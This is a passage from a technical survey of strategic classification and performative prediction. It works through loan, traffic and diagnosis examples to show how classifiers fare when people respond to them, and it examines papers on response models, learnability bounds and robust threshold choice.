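- *Incomplete information error* is the loss that remains because even the best forecast from the available features does not know U.
- *Entropy* is the randomness that would remain if U were known.

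A causal classifier that was optimal on the source distribution has no transfer error, because the link it learned between features and outcome still holds after deployment. Its incomplete information error is higher, because it ignores spurious features, such as education, that carry information about U. A classifier that uses all features has a lower incomplete information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

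Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose forecast chance of repayment is at least 95%, and applicants who game the classifier move to exactly that level but repay only 60% of the time. The 95% forecast has an average log loss of 1.23 nats for them, while an accurate forecast of 60% would have a loss of 0.67, so the transfer error is 0.56. If the lender raises the threshold to 99% and these applicants still repay 60% of the time, the transfer error rises to 1.17, and it keeps growing as the threshold approaches 100%.

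This is a property of the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as mistakes become more confident. A lender that only accepts or rejects misclassifies 40% of these movers at either threshold, and the response can raise its error rate by at most the share of people who move. The upper bound for causal classifiers is also weaker than it looks. With no transfer error, the other two parts add up to the uncertainty about Y given the causal features, which is at most 0.69 nats, the same loss as forecasting 50% for every applicant.

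Góis and colleagues compared the two sides of this trade in simulated populations with one causal and one spurious feature. They first searched a grid of linear classifiers for the one with the lowest error after people responded, using datasets of 20,000 people. As the budget grew, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious feature, until that weight reached zero. In a second test, they chose classifiers for one budget and then gave people a larger one. The causal classifiers kept their accuracy, with zero error when the first budget was at least the max-gap, while those that used the spurious feature got worse. A third test varied how hard each feature was to change. When the spurious feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used it did far worse than the causal one. When the causal feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used both did slightly better,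 because hardly anyone gamed the spurious feature.

They repeated the tests with incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, treating age as the spurious feature, and found the same pattern. But they simulated U and the outcomes from a known causal model, because nobody can observe how the people in the dataset would have responded. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but don't show whether a lender could tell which of its features are causal, which is the harder problem in practice.

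### Predictions that change outcomes directly

The link between features and outcome can also change even when nobody alters a feature. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes the general case, in which a person's chance of a positive outcome depends on both their features and the prediction they receive. Without further assumptions, an analyst needs to know this chance for every combination of features under both predictions.

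In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov reduce it to four numbers. Their linear drift model turns the old chance of a positive outcome at each feature value into a new one:

- where h predicts +1: new chance = a₁ × old chance + a₂
- where h predicts −1: new chance = a₃ × old chance + a₄

The four numbers must keep every probability between 0 and 1. When a₁ = a₃ = 1 and a₂ = a₄ = 0, predictions have no effect.

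Because the model is linear, the induced risk depends on the old distribution only through a few totals:

induced risk = (1 − a₂) × P[h = +1] − a₁ × P[Y = +1, h = +1] + a₃ × P[Y = +1, h = −1] + a₄ × P[h = −1]

All the probabilities on the right refer to the source distribution, so an analyst who knows the four numbers can estimate the induced risk before deployment. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 in 40% of all cases, correctly in 30% and wrongly in 10%, and predicts −1 for another 10% that are positive. Its source risk is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

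When the classifier forecasts which roads will be busy in an app that drivers follow, they avoid the roads it marks as busy and crowd onto the others. Kirev and colleagues represent this response with values such as a₁ = 0.7, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 0.9 and a₄ = 0.1. The classifier marks 40% of roads as busy, but after drivers respond, only 21% of all roads are both marked as busy and actually busy, so the forecast is wrong about 19%. It marks the other 60% as clear, but 9% + 6% = 15% of all roads are marked as clear and turn out busy. The induced risk is therefore 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34.

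Now suppose the classifier predicts whether a disease will progress, and the stress of a bad prognosis makes progression more likely, with a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.2, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0. The classifier gives 40% of all patients a bad prognosis, and 24% + 8% = 32% of all patients get that prognosis and then get worse, so the bad prognosis is wrong for 8% of all patients. Adding the 10% whose progression the classifier missed gives an induced risk of 0.18.

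The formula also assigns each old record the probability that the prediction will be wrong after deployment for someone with that record's old outcome. The induced risk is the average of these probabilities, so their average over a random sample of records is an unbiased estimate of it.

| Prediction and old outcome | Share of records | Cost in general | No effect | Traffic | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
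| +1, positive | 30% | 1 − a₁ − a₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +1, negative | 10% | 1 − a₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −1, positive | 10% | a₃ + a₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, negative | 50% | a₄ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average cost | | | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The table shows the model's main assumption, which is that a person's outcome depends on the prediction and on the outcome they would otherwise have had, and their features make no further difference. For example, a bad prognosis must be equally likely to harm a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old if both would otherwise have recovered.

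A further difficulty in the traffic case is that, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a driver's travel time depends on what the app told other drivers. A forecast that one road will be busy affects other roads too, because drivers divert to them. A classifier that marked 10% of roads as busy instead of 40% would divert fewer cars onto more roads, so a₄ would be smaller. An analyst who reused the first classifier's four numbers for this one would misjudge its performance.

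### How much data and knowledge the estimate needs

For one given classifier, the estimate is about as precise as an ordinary error rate. In the traffic case, 1,000 old records give a standard error of 0.011. If the analyst instead wants to choose among many classifiers, the estimates have to be accurate for all of them at once. Kirev and colleagues write the cost of a record as α₁h(X) + α₂Y + α₃Yh(X) + α₄, where

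- α₁ = (2 − a₁ − 2a₂ − a₃ − 2a₄)/4
- α₂ = (a₃ − a₁)/4
- α₃ = −(a₁ + a₃)/4

and α₄ is a constant that does not affect the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then satisfies:

|induced risk − estimate| ≤ 2(|α₁| + |α₃|) × R + 2((1 + √2)(|α₁| + |α₃|) + |α₂|) × √(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

R is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels in a sample of size n. For threshold rules on a single score and 10,000 records, R is at most 0.043. In the traffic case the bound is then about 0.07 at 95% confidence. Both terms shrink to zero as the sample grows, for any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Kirev and colleagues conclude that a known linear drift does not make a learnable problem unlearnable. (In their title, PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard definition of learnability.)

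The four numbers do not come from the source data, and an error in them does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose the traffic analyst knows only that a₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and that a₄ lies between 0.05 and 0.15 with a₃ = 1 − a₄. Even with unlimited records, the analyst can then narrow the induced risk only to between 0.285 and 0.395. By Theorem 4.2, if the intervals for the four numbers have a total length of ε, and the analyst trains using their midpoints, the classifier with the lowest estimated risk has an induced risk at most ε above the minimum, plus sampling error. Here ε is 0.4, too large to be of much use, but a direct calculation from the cost table lowers the bound to 0.14.

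Proposition 4.1 shows that no cleverer method could remove this error. Imagine a population in which everyone has the same features and half would have a positive outcome, so the only choice is to predict +1 for all or −1 for all. Let a₁ be at the bottom of its interval in one world and at the top in another, and set the remaining numbers so that +1 is the better prediction in one world and −1 in the other. The old records look identical in both, so any method chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, and the mistake costs ε/4. (The published proof swaps the two worlds at one point, but the result is unaffected.)

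Kirev and colleagues also cite the proposition as evidence that learning is impossible when the shift is arbitrary. The proposition concerns linear drift with partly known numbers, but it is enough to support the claim. If nothing is known about a₁, its interval can have length 1, and the unavoidable excess is 0.25 no matter how many records the analyst has. Arbitrary shifts include this case and many worse ones.

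When a shift changes features and outcomes together, the importance weight is defined for each pair of features and outcome instead of for feature values alone. In the gaming version of the loan example, a past borrower with a score of 0.55 gets a weight of 1.58 if they repaid and 1.96 if they defaulted, because the newcomers at that score default more often. Under improvement, both weights are 1.75. Reweighting the old records this way gives the induced risk under any kind of shift, provided those records already contain every combination of features and outcome.

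Their learnability theorem for this setting also requires that the weights have an upper limit and depend on the classifier only through its prediction for the person in question. The loan example violates the second condition. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55 both accept an applicant with a score of 0.55, but the weight on that score is 1.75 with the lower threshold and 2 with the higher one, because newcomers gather just above the threshold. The theorem therefore does not cover people who move to meet a published cutoff, which is the central case in strategic classification.

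### What the experiments measured

Kirev and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on three datasets, with ten runs for each setting.

The synthetic data consist of 5,000 points with two features, and the drift follows the diagnosis example, with a₁ = 1 − a, a₂ = a, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0. The second dataset is a class-balanced selection from a Kaggle competition on credit scoring, with ten features, and the third is the Californian income data. For the credit and income data, a = 1 means no drift and a = 0 means the strongest drift. On the synthetic and credit data, as on the income data, the performative method pulled ahead as the drift grew, and its accuracy was as high as 1 under strong drift.

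That last figure is weak evidence of the method's skill. At the strongest setting on the income data, the drift gives everyone an income above $50,000 whatever the prediction, so a rule that predicts a high income for everyone is always right. On this data, the drift has a₁ = a, a₂ = 1 − a, a₃ = a² and a₄ = 1 − a². By the cost table, the error probability of predicting a high income is 0 for people whose old outcome was a high income and a for the others. For predicting a low income, the probabilities are 1 and 1 − a². So when a is below 0.618, the best rule is to predict a high income for everyone, even if the analyst knows each person's old outcome. Its accuracy on balanced data is 1 − a/2, or 75% at a = 0.5. On the credit data, a constant prediction is also best when a is below about 0.52. In roughly the stronger half of the settings, therefore, the performative method could win just by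 learning to ignore the features.

The simulated drift also followed the formula that the method took as input. The experiments show that the method works when the four numbers are right, but not how often a linear drift describes real people.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

The diagnosis is a *self-fulfilling* prediction, which makes the predicted outcome more likely, and the traffic forecast is a *self-negating* one, which makes it less likely. The diagnosis lowers the induced risk and the forecast raises it, but neither change shows whether deployment did any good. The diagnostic classifier's risk fell from 0.20 to 0.18 only because two in every hundred patients got worse when they would otherwise have recovered. If a hospital instead treats everyone with a bad prognosis and saves half of those who would have deteriorated (a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1, a₄ = 0), the induced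 risk rises to 0.35, and the extra errors are the patients the hospital saved. This is the same kind of drift as the traffic app's, but only the hospital has reason to welcome it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts researchers who see such effects as potentially useful with those who want to counteract them.

Economists and sociologists debated for decades whether anyone can accurately forecast events that are affected by the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can falsify them. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that a forecast can still be accurate after it is published. If announcing a probability p leads to a true probability r(p), and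 r is continuous, then some p between 0 and 1 satisfies r(p) = p. For example, if announcing that a road will be busy with probability p makes it busy with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, the forecaster can announce 0.5625 and be right.

They did not say how to find such a forecast. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even if r jumps, provided the forecaster can randomise and observe how outcomes respond to published forecasts. The resulting forecasts are *calibrated* overall and within many subgroups, meaning that about 70% of cases with a forecast of 70% turn out positive.

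But a calibrated forecast can still be a very poor one. Suppose a bank's customers all withdraw their money if the forecast chance of a bank run is above 50%, and none do if it is below 50%. At exactly 50%, a run happens half the time. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, but has an expected squared error of 0.25 and explains none of the variation in outcomes. Any other forecast would have a lower error, and announcing either 0% or 100% would have none. Refitting on the new data would not help, because 50% is the best forecast given those data. An analyst who saw only the forecasts and outcomes would not see that the forecasts influence the outcomes, and would conclude that runs on this bank are random events whose probability the forecaster had estimated correctly.

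## Modelling how people will respond

Old records do not show how people will respond to a new classifier, so a lender that wants a single figure for the induced risk has to supply its own response model. It can then simulate the population after deployment and count the classifier's mistakes.

### Simulating the response

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a response model.
2. For each source record, use the model to work out which features that person would have after facing the candidate classifier h.
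3. Assign the outcome. Under gaming, the person keeps the recorded outcome. Under improvement, someone who moves gets the chance of repayment that goes with the new features, which the lender estimates from its old records.
4. Apply h to the new features and average the errors.
5. Repeat with other plausible models.

In the loan example, suppose a past borrower scored 0.45 and defaulted, and the threshold is 0.5. With B = 0.2, this person crosses the threshold with probability 0.75. Under gaming, they still default, so the lender is wrong with probability 0.75. Under improvement, if they move, their new score averages 0.575 and they default with probability 0.425, so the lender is wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.425 ≈ 0.32. Averaging these probabilities gives a steadier estimate than drawing a random outcome for each person.

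In the fifth step, combining budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with the two outcome rules gives induced risks between 0.23 and 0.26 for a threshold of 0.6. If the lender knew only that at most 15% of people would move (the share when B is 0.3), its interval would run from 0.11 to 0.41. The narrower range is only as reliable as the list of models behind it, and it doesn't account for responses missing from that list.

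Simulation also works where reweighting fails, because it can move people to combinations of features that no past borrower had. The lender already has the outcomes it needs if people are gaming the classifier, but if they are improving, it still has to guess how often people with the new combination repay.

### Comparing many classifiers on the same records

Once the lender has fixed a response model and an outcome rule, the estimate for one classifier is subject to ordinary sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that an estimate from 1,000 records is within 0.043 of the model's exact value with 95% confidence. If the lender compares many classifiers and picks the one with the lowest estimate, all the estimates must be accurate at once. For the 61 thresholds from 0.20 to 0.80 in steps of 0.01, this widens the margin only to 0.063.

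This calculation requires a finite list. For infinite classes, learning theory uses the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can accept a lower score and reject a higher one. The number of records needed grows with this dimension. When people respond, the relevant class consists of the rules that link a person's *original* features to the final decision. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, call the VC dimension of that class the *strategic VC dimension* and prove that for linear classifiers it never exceeds the ordinary one. Threshold rules illustrate this. If everyone within 0.2 of a threshold of 0.7 moves up to it, the classifier accepts exactly those who started at 0.5 or above, so the rule on original scores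 is also a threshold rule.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a much worse case, a class with a VC dimension of 1 whose strategic VC dimension is infinite, however short the distance people can move. To see how responses can have this effect, suppose three groups of people have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and can move by up to 0.01. Each of the eight possible selections of groups has its own rule, which accepts one exact score within 0.01 of each selected group, and no two rules accept the same score. Before anyone moves, no two scores can be labelled in all four ways, because each score is accepted by at most one rule. After people move, the eight rules produce every possible combination of accepted groups. The same construction works for any number of groups.

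Lenders do not use such rules, and limits on how people can change their features also help. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) considers the case where each person can switch to at most k other sets of features and the possible switches are known. The required sample then grows by a factor of about log k, which only triples when k goes from 10 to 1,000. A large dimension is not always a problem either, because for the loss studied in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022), the dimension gives an upper limit on the number of records needed but no lower limit.

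All of these results take the response model as given. More records bring the estimate closer to the risk under that model, which may differ from the risk under how people actually respond.

### The standard model

The usual model in strategic classification has people weigh the benefit of a prediction against the cost of changing their features. If the benefit is the classifier's output h, which is +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, a rejected person gains 2 by being accepted. They therefore find the features that h would accept at the lowest cost, and change to them if that cost is below 2. For a linear classifier and a cost that grows with the square of the distance, the person either moves to the nearest point on the boundary or stays put.

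In the loan example, unlike in the standard model, attempts at gaming can fail, and successful applicants land at various points above the threshold. The standard model makes gaming much easier to deal with. If everyone within 0.2 of the threshold succeeds, the lender can raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 and accept exactly the people it would have accepted without gaming, so its error rate stays at 0.25.

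Some response models involve no optimisation. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe one by Mofakhami and colleagues in which rejected applicants replace some of their features with those of randomly chosen people. This avoids a weakness of the standard model, which can turn a real person's record into one that no person could have.

### Responses to non-linear classifiers

When the classifier is a neural network, no formula gives the accepted point with the lowest cost, so an algorithm has to search for it. The classifier's decision gives the search no direction, because it stays at −1 until it jumps to +1. A common remedy is to replace the decision with the classifier's score s, which is positive where the classifier accepts, and gradually increase s minus cost. With a linear score and a squared-distance cost, this *gradient response* moves everyone the same distance in the same direction.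 Some people move further past the boundary than they need to, while others never reach it even though crossing would have been worth the cost.

Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, instead search for the cheapest point z that satisfies two constraints: the score must exceed a small margin, and the cost must be below 2. They combine these in one expression:

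cost(x, z) − λ × (s(z) − margin) + μ × (cost(x, z) − 2)

The algorithm changes z to lower the expression and changes λ and μ, which cannot be negative, to raise it. As long as z breaks a constraint, the matching multiplier grows and pushes z back. On a linear classifier, this *Lagrangian response* matched the exact solution. (Their longer paper, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), prints a plus sign before the term with λ, which would penalise acceptance.)

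Both papers claim that the method is certain to find the best response if the score s and the cost are convex. This is wrong about the score, which has to be concave for the guarantee to hold. For example, s(z) = z² − 1 is convex, but a person at 0.1 can gain acceptance by moving to either 1 or −1. Both are local optima, and moving to 1 has the lower cost. A neural network's score is usually neither convex nor concave.

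The method is still useful because it ends by checking the point it finds for each person, and leaves the person where they are if that point is not accepted or costs too much to reach. Everyone it moves across the boundary could therefore really cross it, so their number is a lower bound on how many people would cross under the standard model. Of two methods that apply this check, the one that moves more people across the boundary is closer to the true response.

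In the 2026 paper, Geary and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets. The Lagrangian response moved more people across the decision boundary on all nine datasets for linear classifiers, and on eight for small neural networks. On the public credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the gradient response moved 5% of people across the neural network's boundary, while the Lagrangian response moved 21%. An analyst who relied on the gradient response would have missed at least three quarters of the people who could cross.

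These percentages depend on how hard the researchers make it for people in the simulation to move. For linear classifiers on the same credit data, the Lagrangian response moved 25% of people in the 2026 paper and 49% in the 2025 paper. A lower bound on the number of movers can also overestimate risk. Under gaming, a rejected applicant who would repay corrects one of the lender's mistakes by crossing the decision boundary, so missing that person raises the estimate.

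Simulated responses can lower accuracy substantially. In the 2025 experiments, a neural network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 74% of the unchanged credit records, but only 50% after the Lagrangian response. Training against that response raised accuracy after the response to 54% but lowered accuracy on the unchanged records to 62%.

### When people are not rational maximisers

Even an exact solution to the standard model is wrong if people do not behave as it assumes. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, study this *behavioural mismatch* with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. They build three tendencies into their response model:

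- **Loss aversion.** People weigh the cost of an attempt more heavily than an equal gain, by a factor of 2.25 in the main experiments.
- **Reference bias.** People judge their prospects only roughly, and those who think they are far from acceptance give up.
- **Probability distortion.** People overrate small chances and underrate large ones. The formula for this has a parameter γ, and with γ = 0.6, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and an 80% chance as about 60%.

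The mismatch can hurt the lender in two ways. The first is *over-defence*, which is protection against moves that people do not make. Suppose the lender sets its threshold at 0.7 because it expects all applicants within 0.2 of the threshold to game their way up to it. If applicants treat a squared-distance cost as 2.25 times its actual size, their reach shrinks to 0.133. The lender then rejects everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.567, although most of them would repay, and its error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.254.

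*Under-defence* is the opposite mistake. If people are willing to move by up to 0.3, the same threshold lets in those who started between 0.4 and 0.5, and the error rate is 0.26. The additional errors come from people who start too far from the threshold for an attempt to be rational but make one anyway. Lv and colleagues instead attribute under-defence to people who overshoot the point where a rational person would stop, but moving further past the threshold doesn't change the classifier's decision.

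In simulations on six datasets, a classifier trained for rational responses lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when people followed the psychological tendencies instead. On the credit data, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. A classifier trained with the prospect-theory model reached 82.4% on the same simulated people. In a separate test, removing any one of the three tendencies from that model lowered accuracy by between 1.1 and 1.5 points.

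These results probably overstate what a lender would gain, because the simulated people had the same kinds of bias as the model that the winning classifier was trained on. The paper's formal result that a mismatch leaves an irreducible error is also weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the classifier misclassifies some people near the boundary and concludes that the classifier's error is above zero, which would be true even without a mismatch.

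Lv and colleagues propose estimating the psychological parameters from each person's features before and after they respond. A lender rarely has both, because most new applicants have never applied before.

### Fitting a model to earlier deployments

A lender that has already deployed a few classifiers can use the applications they attracted to model how applicants respond. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) describes a three-step method. First, the lender deploys a variety of classifiers and records the resulting data. It then chooses a family of response models with an adjustable parameter β, such as the distance people can move, and finds the β that best fits the data. Finally, without collecting more data, it computes the classifier with the lowest induced risk under the fitted model.

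Two errors separate the fitted model from reality. The *misspecification error* is the largest gap, over all classifiers in the class, between the true induced risk and the risk under the model that would fit best with unlimited data. The *statistical error* is the largest gap between that model and the one fitted to the n observations at hand. The estimate for any classifier is therefore off by at most the sum of the two. The chosen classifier could look better than it is by this amount, and the induced-optimal one could look worse than it is by the same amount. Hence:

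excess induced risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

If 90% of people respond as the model describes, the misspecification error for a yes-or-no decision is at most 0.10, however the other 10% respond. This follows from applying the share-of-movers argument to the people whose responses the model gets wrong.

The statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but the misspecification error does not shrink with more data. Methods that search for a good classifier without a response model avoid the misspecification error but learn far more slowly. For one such method, the excess risk shrinks as n^(−1/(d + 1)), where d is the number of adjustable weights. With a dozen weights and 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, that rate gives 0.49, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. A mediocre response model can therefore outperform a search without one at any sample size a lender could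 collect.

Lin and Zrnic's simulations showed this pattern. In one, people's cost grew with the distance to the power 2, 2.5 or 3, while the fitted model always assumed a power of 2. When the assumption was right, the excess risk soon approached zero. When it was wrong, the excess risk quickly levelled off above zero, while the model-free search's excess risk fell slowly. Simple retraining that ignored the response also stopped at a worse classifier.

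The method assumes that each observation comes from a classifier drawn at random. A lender could not realistically announce 10,000 scorecards, and usually has data from three or four. Those data may be enough to fit one parameter, but they are unlikely to show whether the whole family of models is wrong.

The choice of what to fit also matters. For threshold rules, Lin and Zrnic assume that everyone within β below the threshold moves exactly onto it. To estimate β, the lender counts the new applicants in a narrow window around the threshold and picks the β for which the same share of old applicants scored within β below it. In the loan example, applicants land exactly on the threshold only by chance. A window of 0.01 on either side contains 2% of applicants, so the lender estimates β at 0.02. It would get the same figure if nobody had responded, because as many people leave the lower half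 of the window as arrive in the upper half.

The same wrong model does well if the lender fits it to the acceptance rate. At a threshold of 0.5, acceptances rise by 0.10, which gives β = 0.10. The best threshold under the fitted model is then 0.6, which is the induced-optimal one. Under improvement, the model predicts an induced risk of 0.245, close to the true value of 0.24. The lender's decisions depend mostly on how many people cross the threshold, which the model gets right even though it is wrong about where they end up.

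### Learning from logged predictions

When predictions change outcomes directly, for example when a forecast of default raises a borrower's interest rate, the lender needs to know what would have happened under a different forecast. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when this can be estimated from past data. They assume that features stay fixed and that a forecast affects only the person it is about. They propose recording each forecast with the features and the outcome, then training a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the forecast.

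Recording the forecast is not enough by itself. Suppose borrowers have a risk feature x between 0 and 1, the old forecast always equalled x, and the lender lost 0.5x of each loan on average. The feature may account for the whole loss, or it may account for 0.3x while the interest rate set from the forecast accounts for the other 0.2x. The records fit both explanations equally well. If the lender halves all its forecasts, the average loss stays at 0.5x under the first explanation and falls to 0.4x under the second.

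Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can separate the two effects:

- **Randomness.** If the lender adds some chance variation to its forecasts, similar borrowers get different rates, and the lender can compare them.
- **Overparameterisation.** If the old forecast was a more complicated function of the features than the direct link from features to outcome, its irregularities show up in the outcomes only to the extent that the forecast affects them.
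- **Discreteness.** If the forecast takes only a few values, it jumps where the direct effect of the features is smooth. A jump in losses between borrowers just below and just above a cutoff then reveals the effect of the rate.

The last comparison fails if applicants game their way over the cutoff, because the two groups then differ in more than their rates. The comparison is safer when applicants could not foresee the forecasts.

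They also calculate how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the problem. If the forecast adds α times its value to the outcome, and a model is fitted to features alone under the old forecasts, its squared error under the new forecasts rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. In the example, with α = 0.2 and x spread evenly, halving the forecasts adds 0.04 × 1/12, or about 0.003, to the squared error.

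### What a wrong model costs

The next table shows what happens in the improvement version of the loan example when the lender picks the threshold that looks best under its response model. The true response has B = 0.2.

| What the lender believes | Threshold it picks | Induced risk it expects | Induced risk it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| B = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.2425 |
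| B = 0.2 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| B = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.2425 |
| Everyone within 0.2 moves onto the threshold | 0.70 | 0.230 | 0.250 |
| Rejected applicants become like randomly chosen people | 0.61 | 0.236 | 0.240 |

A lender that believes B is 0.3 picks a threshold of 0.65 and expects an induced risk of 0.2275, but the actual risk is 0.2425. Although the estimate is off by 0.015, the chosen threshold's risk is only 0.0025 above the minimum. The induced risk is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error in B has a much smaller effect on the quality of the choice. Over thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, the two values of B give risks that differ by at most 0.02, so the general bound on the excess risk is 0.04, sixteen times the actual excess.

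A lender that uses a model of how applicants respond to choose a classifier can tolerate more error in that model than one that has to report the classifier's risk accurately. It should expect the estimated risk of the chosen classifier to be too low more often than too high, because picking the lowest estimate favours classifiers whose risk the model underestimates.

How well a response model describes individual behaviour is a poor guide to how useful it is. In the fifth row, the lender has the right distance but wrongly assumes that every attempt succeeds. It therefore raises its threshold twice as far as it should and does exactly as badly as if it had ignored the response. The model in the last row has almost nothing in common with the true response, yet it leads to nearly the best threshold.

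### Choosing for the worst case

If the lender cannot settle on one response model, it can evaluate each classifier under several and judge it by the worst result. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* uses this idea for the H-divergence, and a lender with explicit models can apply it to the induced risk. If B may be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and applicants improve, the threshold with the lowest worst-case risk is 0.55. This guarantees a risk of at most 0.2475 over that range. With B = 0.2, the actual risk is 0.2425, the same as for the lender that believed in B = 0.3, but here it is within the guaranteed limit.

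The threshold that minimizes the worst-case risk depends on which responses the set includes. If the set also allows for the possibility that applicants are gaming, that threshold rises to 0.633 and the guaranteed risk to 0.258. A larger set makes the guarantee more likely to hold but less informative.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a nominal model of how people respond and consider every response close to it. They define closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far one distribution is from another, and allow up to ρ for each classifier. They then choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. If the true response is within ρ of the nominal model, that classifier's true loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss. They also prove guarantees on how close the result comes to the true optimum.

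For a lender that counts mistakes, this method never changes which classifier it chooses. The worst distribution in the set makes misclassified people more common and everyone else rarer, so the worst-case error rate depends only on ρ and the error rate under the nominal model, and it rises with both. The classifier with the lowest simulated error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Suppose the nominal model has B = 0.3 and the true response has B = 0.2, which is about 0.014 nats away. A lender that sets ρ to this distance still picks a threshold of 0.65, but it reports a risk of at most 0.30 instead of 0.2275. With a loss that has many possible values, such as squared error, the method can also change the lender's choice.

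*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) instead defines its set by transport distance from the observed data. Its algorithms lead to a classifier that is stable under retraining against the worst case, and the paper bounds how far that classifier can be from the performative optimum. Like other results based on transport distance, these guarantees need regularity conditions that the 0–1 error of a threshold rule does not satisfy.

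For some lenders and many public bodies, one bad deployment would be unacceptable. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study a decision maker who commits to one classifier without knowing exactly what it costs people to change. They prove that for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the assumed cost can reduce accuracy to a trivial level in the worst case.

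A small error in B, the distance people can move their scores, can cause many mistakes when applicants' scores are clustered. In a simple population, half of the applicants score 0.6 and repay, the other half score 0.5 and default, and anyone may game their score. A lender that believes people can move by 0.09 sets a threshold of 0.6 and expects no mistakes. If they can actually move by 0.11, every defaulter crosses the threshold, and the lender is wrong about half of its applicants. In the loan example, a small error in B affects only a few applicants because their scores are spread evenly.

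Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore minimise the worst-case risk over a set of possible costs. Their algorithms run entirely before deployment and approach the best worst-case solution at a rate of about 1/√T, where T is the number of computation steps. They also show that it helps to penalise a linear classifier for weights that people can easily exploit. For example, if applicants can change the entries on the form by a fixed number of dollars in total, the most they can change their score is that number times the largest weight in absolute value.

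In the population with two scores, a lender that allows for any reach between 0.05 and 0.14 can set its threshold at 0.65. Every applicant who would repay can meet that threshold and no defaulter can, so the lender makes no mistakes for any reach in that range. At a reach of 0.16, just outside the range, all the defaulters meet the threshold too, and the error rate is again 0.5.

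## Testing the estimate

A lender that guards against a range of responses has to guess the range, and it can check the guess only by observing people who face the classifier. Most published tests don't include such people. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their bounds on simulated responses and left experiments with real people to future work.

### Simulated responses

Liu and colleagues generated some of their populations from causal graphs. In the covariate-shift version, a feature X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ is 1.2X₁ plus noise, and X₃ is −X₁² plus noise. The label is +1 when X₂ is positive. Once the classifier h has made its decisions, X₁ becomes

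X₁ + c × (h(X) − 1)

where c is a positive number that sets the strength of the response. Accepted people stay where they are, because h(X) is 1 for them, and rejected people drop by 2c. This describes discouragement better than strategy, since a lower X₁ tends to lower X₂ and makes a positive label less likely. Loan applicants who want to be accepted would move the other way.

The target-shift version draws each person's label first, then features that depend on it, and updates the label after the decision.

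For each population, Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and considered every threshold on its output. The source-optimal classifier used the threshold with the fewest errors on the original data. To find the induced-optimal classifier, they applied the population's response to each threshold and chose the one with the fewest errors on the resulting data. They then compared the excess induced risk of the source-optimal classifier with their upper bound, and the larger of the induced-optimal classifier's two risks with their lower bound.

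The source-optimal classifier had a positive excess on all four datasets, and every bound held. The upper bounds were similar in size to the true excess under target shift but loose under covariate shift, as in the loan example. The lower bounds were similar in size to the observed errors, except on one target-shift dataset.

The bounds were expected to hold, because a correct theorem can't fail on data that meet its assumptions. The experiments can show only how tight the bounds are for the responses the researchers chose. The covariate-shift data are also an odd test of the excess, because the label depends on X₂ alone, so a linear rule that puts all its weight on X₂ would make no mistakes before or after the response. If the regression used all three features, as the description implies, the excess arose because the fitted weights differed from that rule and Liu and colleagues then varied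 only the threshold.

#### Credit scores with an assumed update rule

Liu and colleagues' other experiment starts from more than 300,000 TransUnion credit scores. They turned the scores into a density for each of four demographic groups and sampled equal numbers from each group. Each person has a hidden score Q between 0 and 1 and repays with probability Q. The lender sees the person's group label, two noisy copies of that label, and a feature equal to 1.5Q plus uniform noise of up to 0.1 either way. It estimates Q from these and applies the most accurate threshold.

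After each round, the score changes by the rule

new Q = old Q × (1 + α_D + α_Y)

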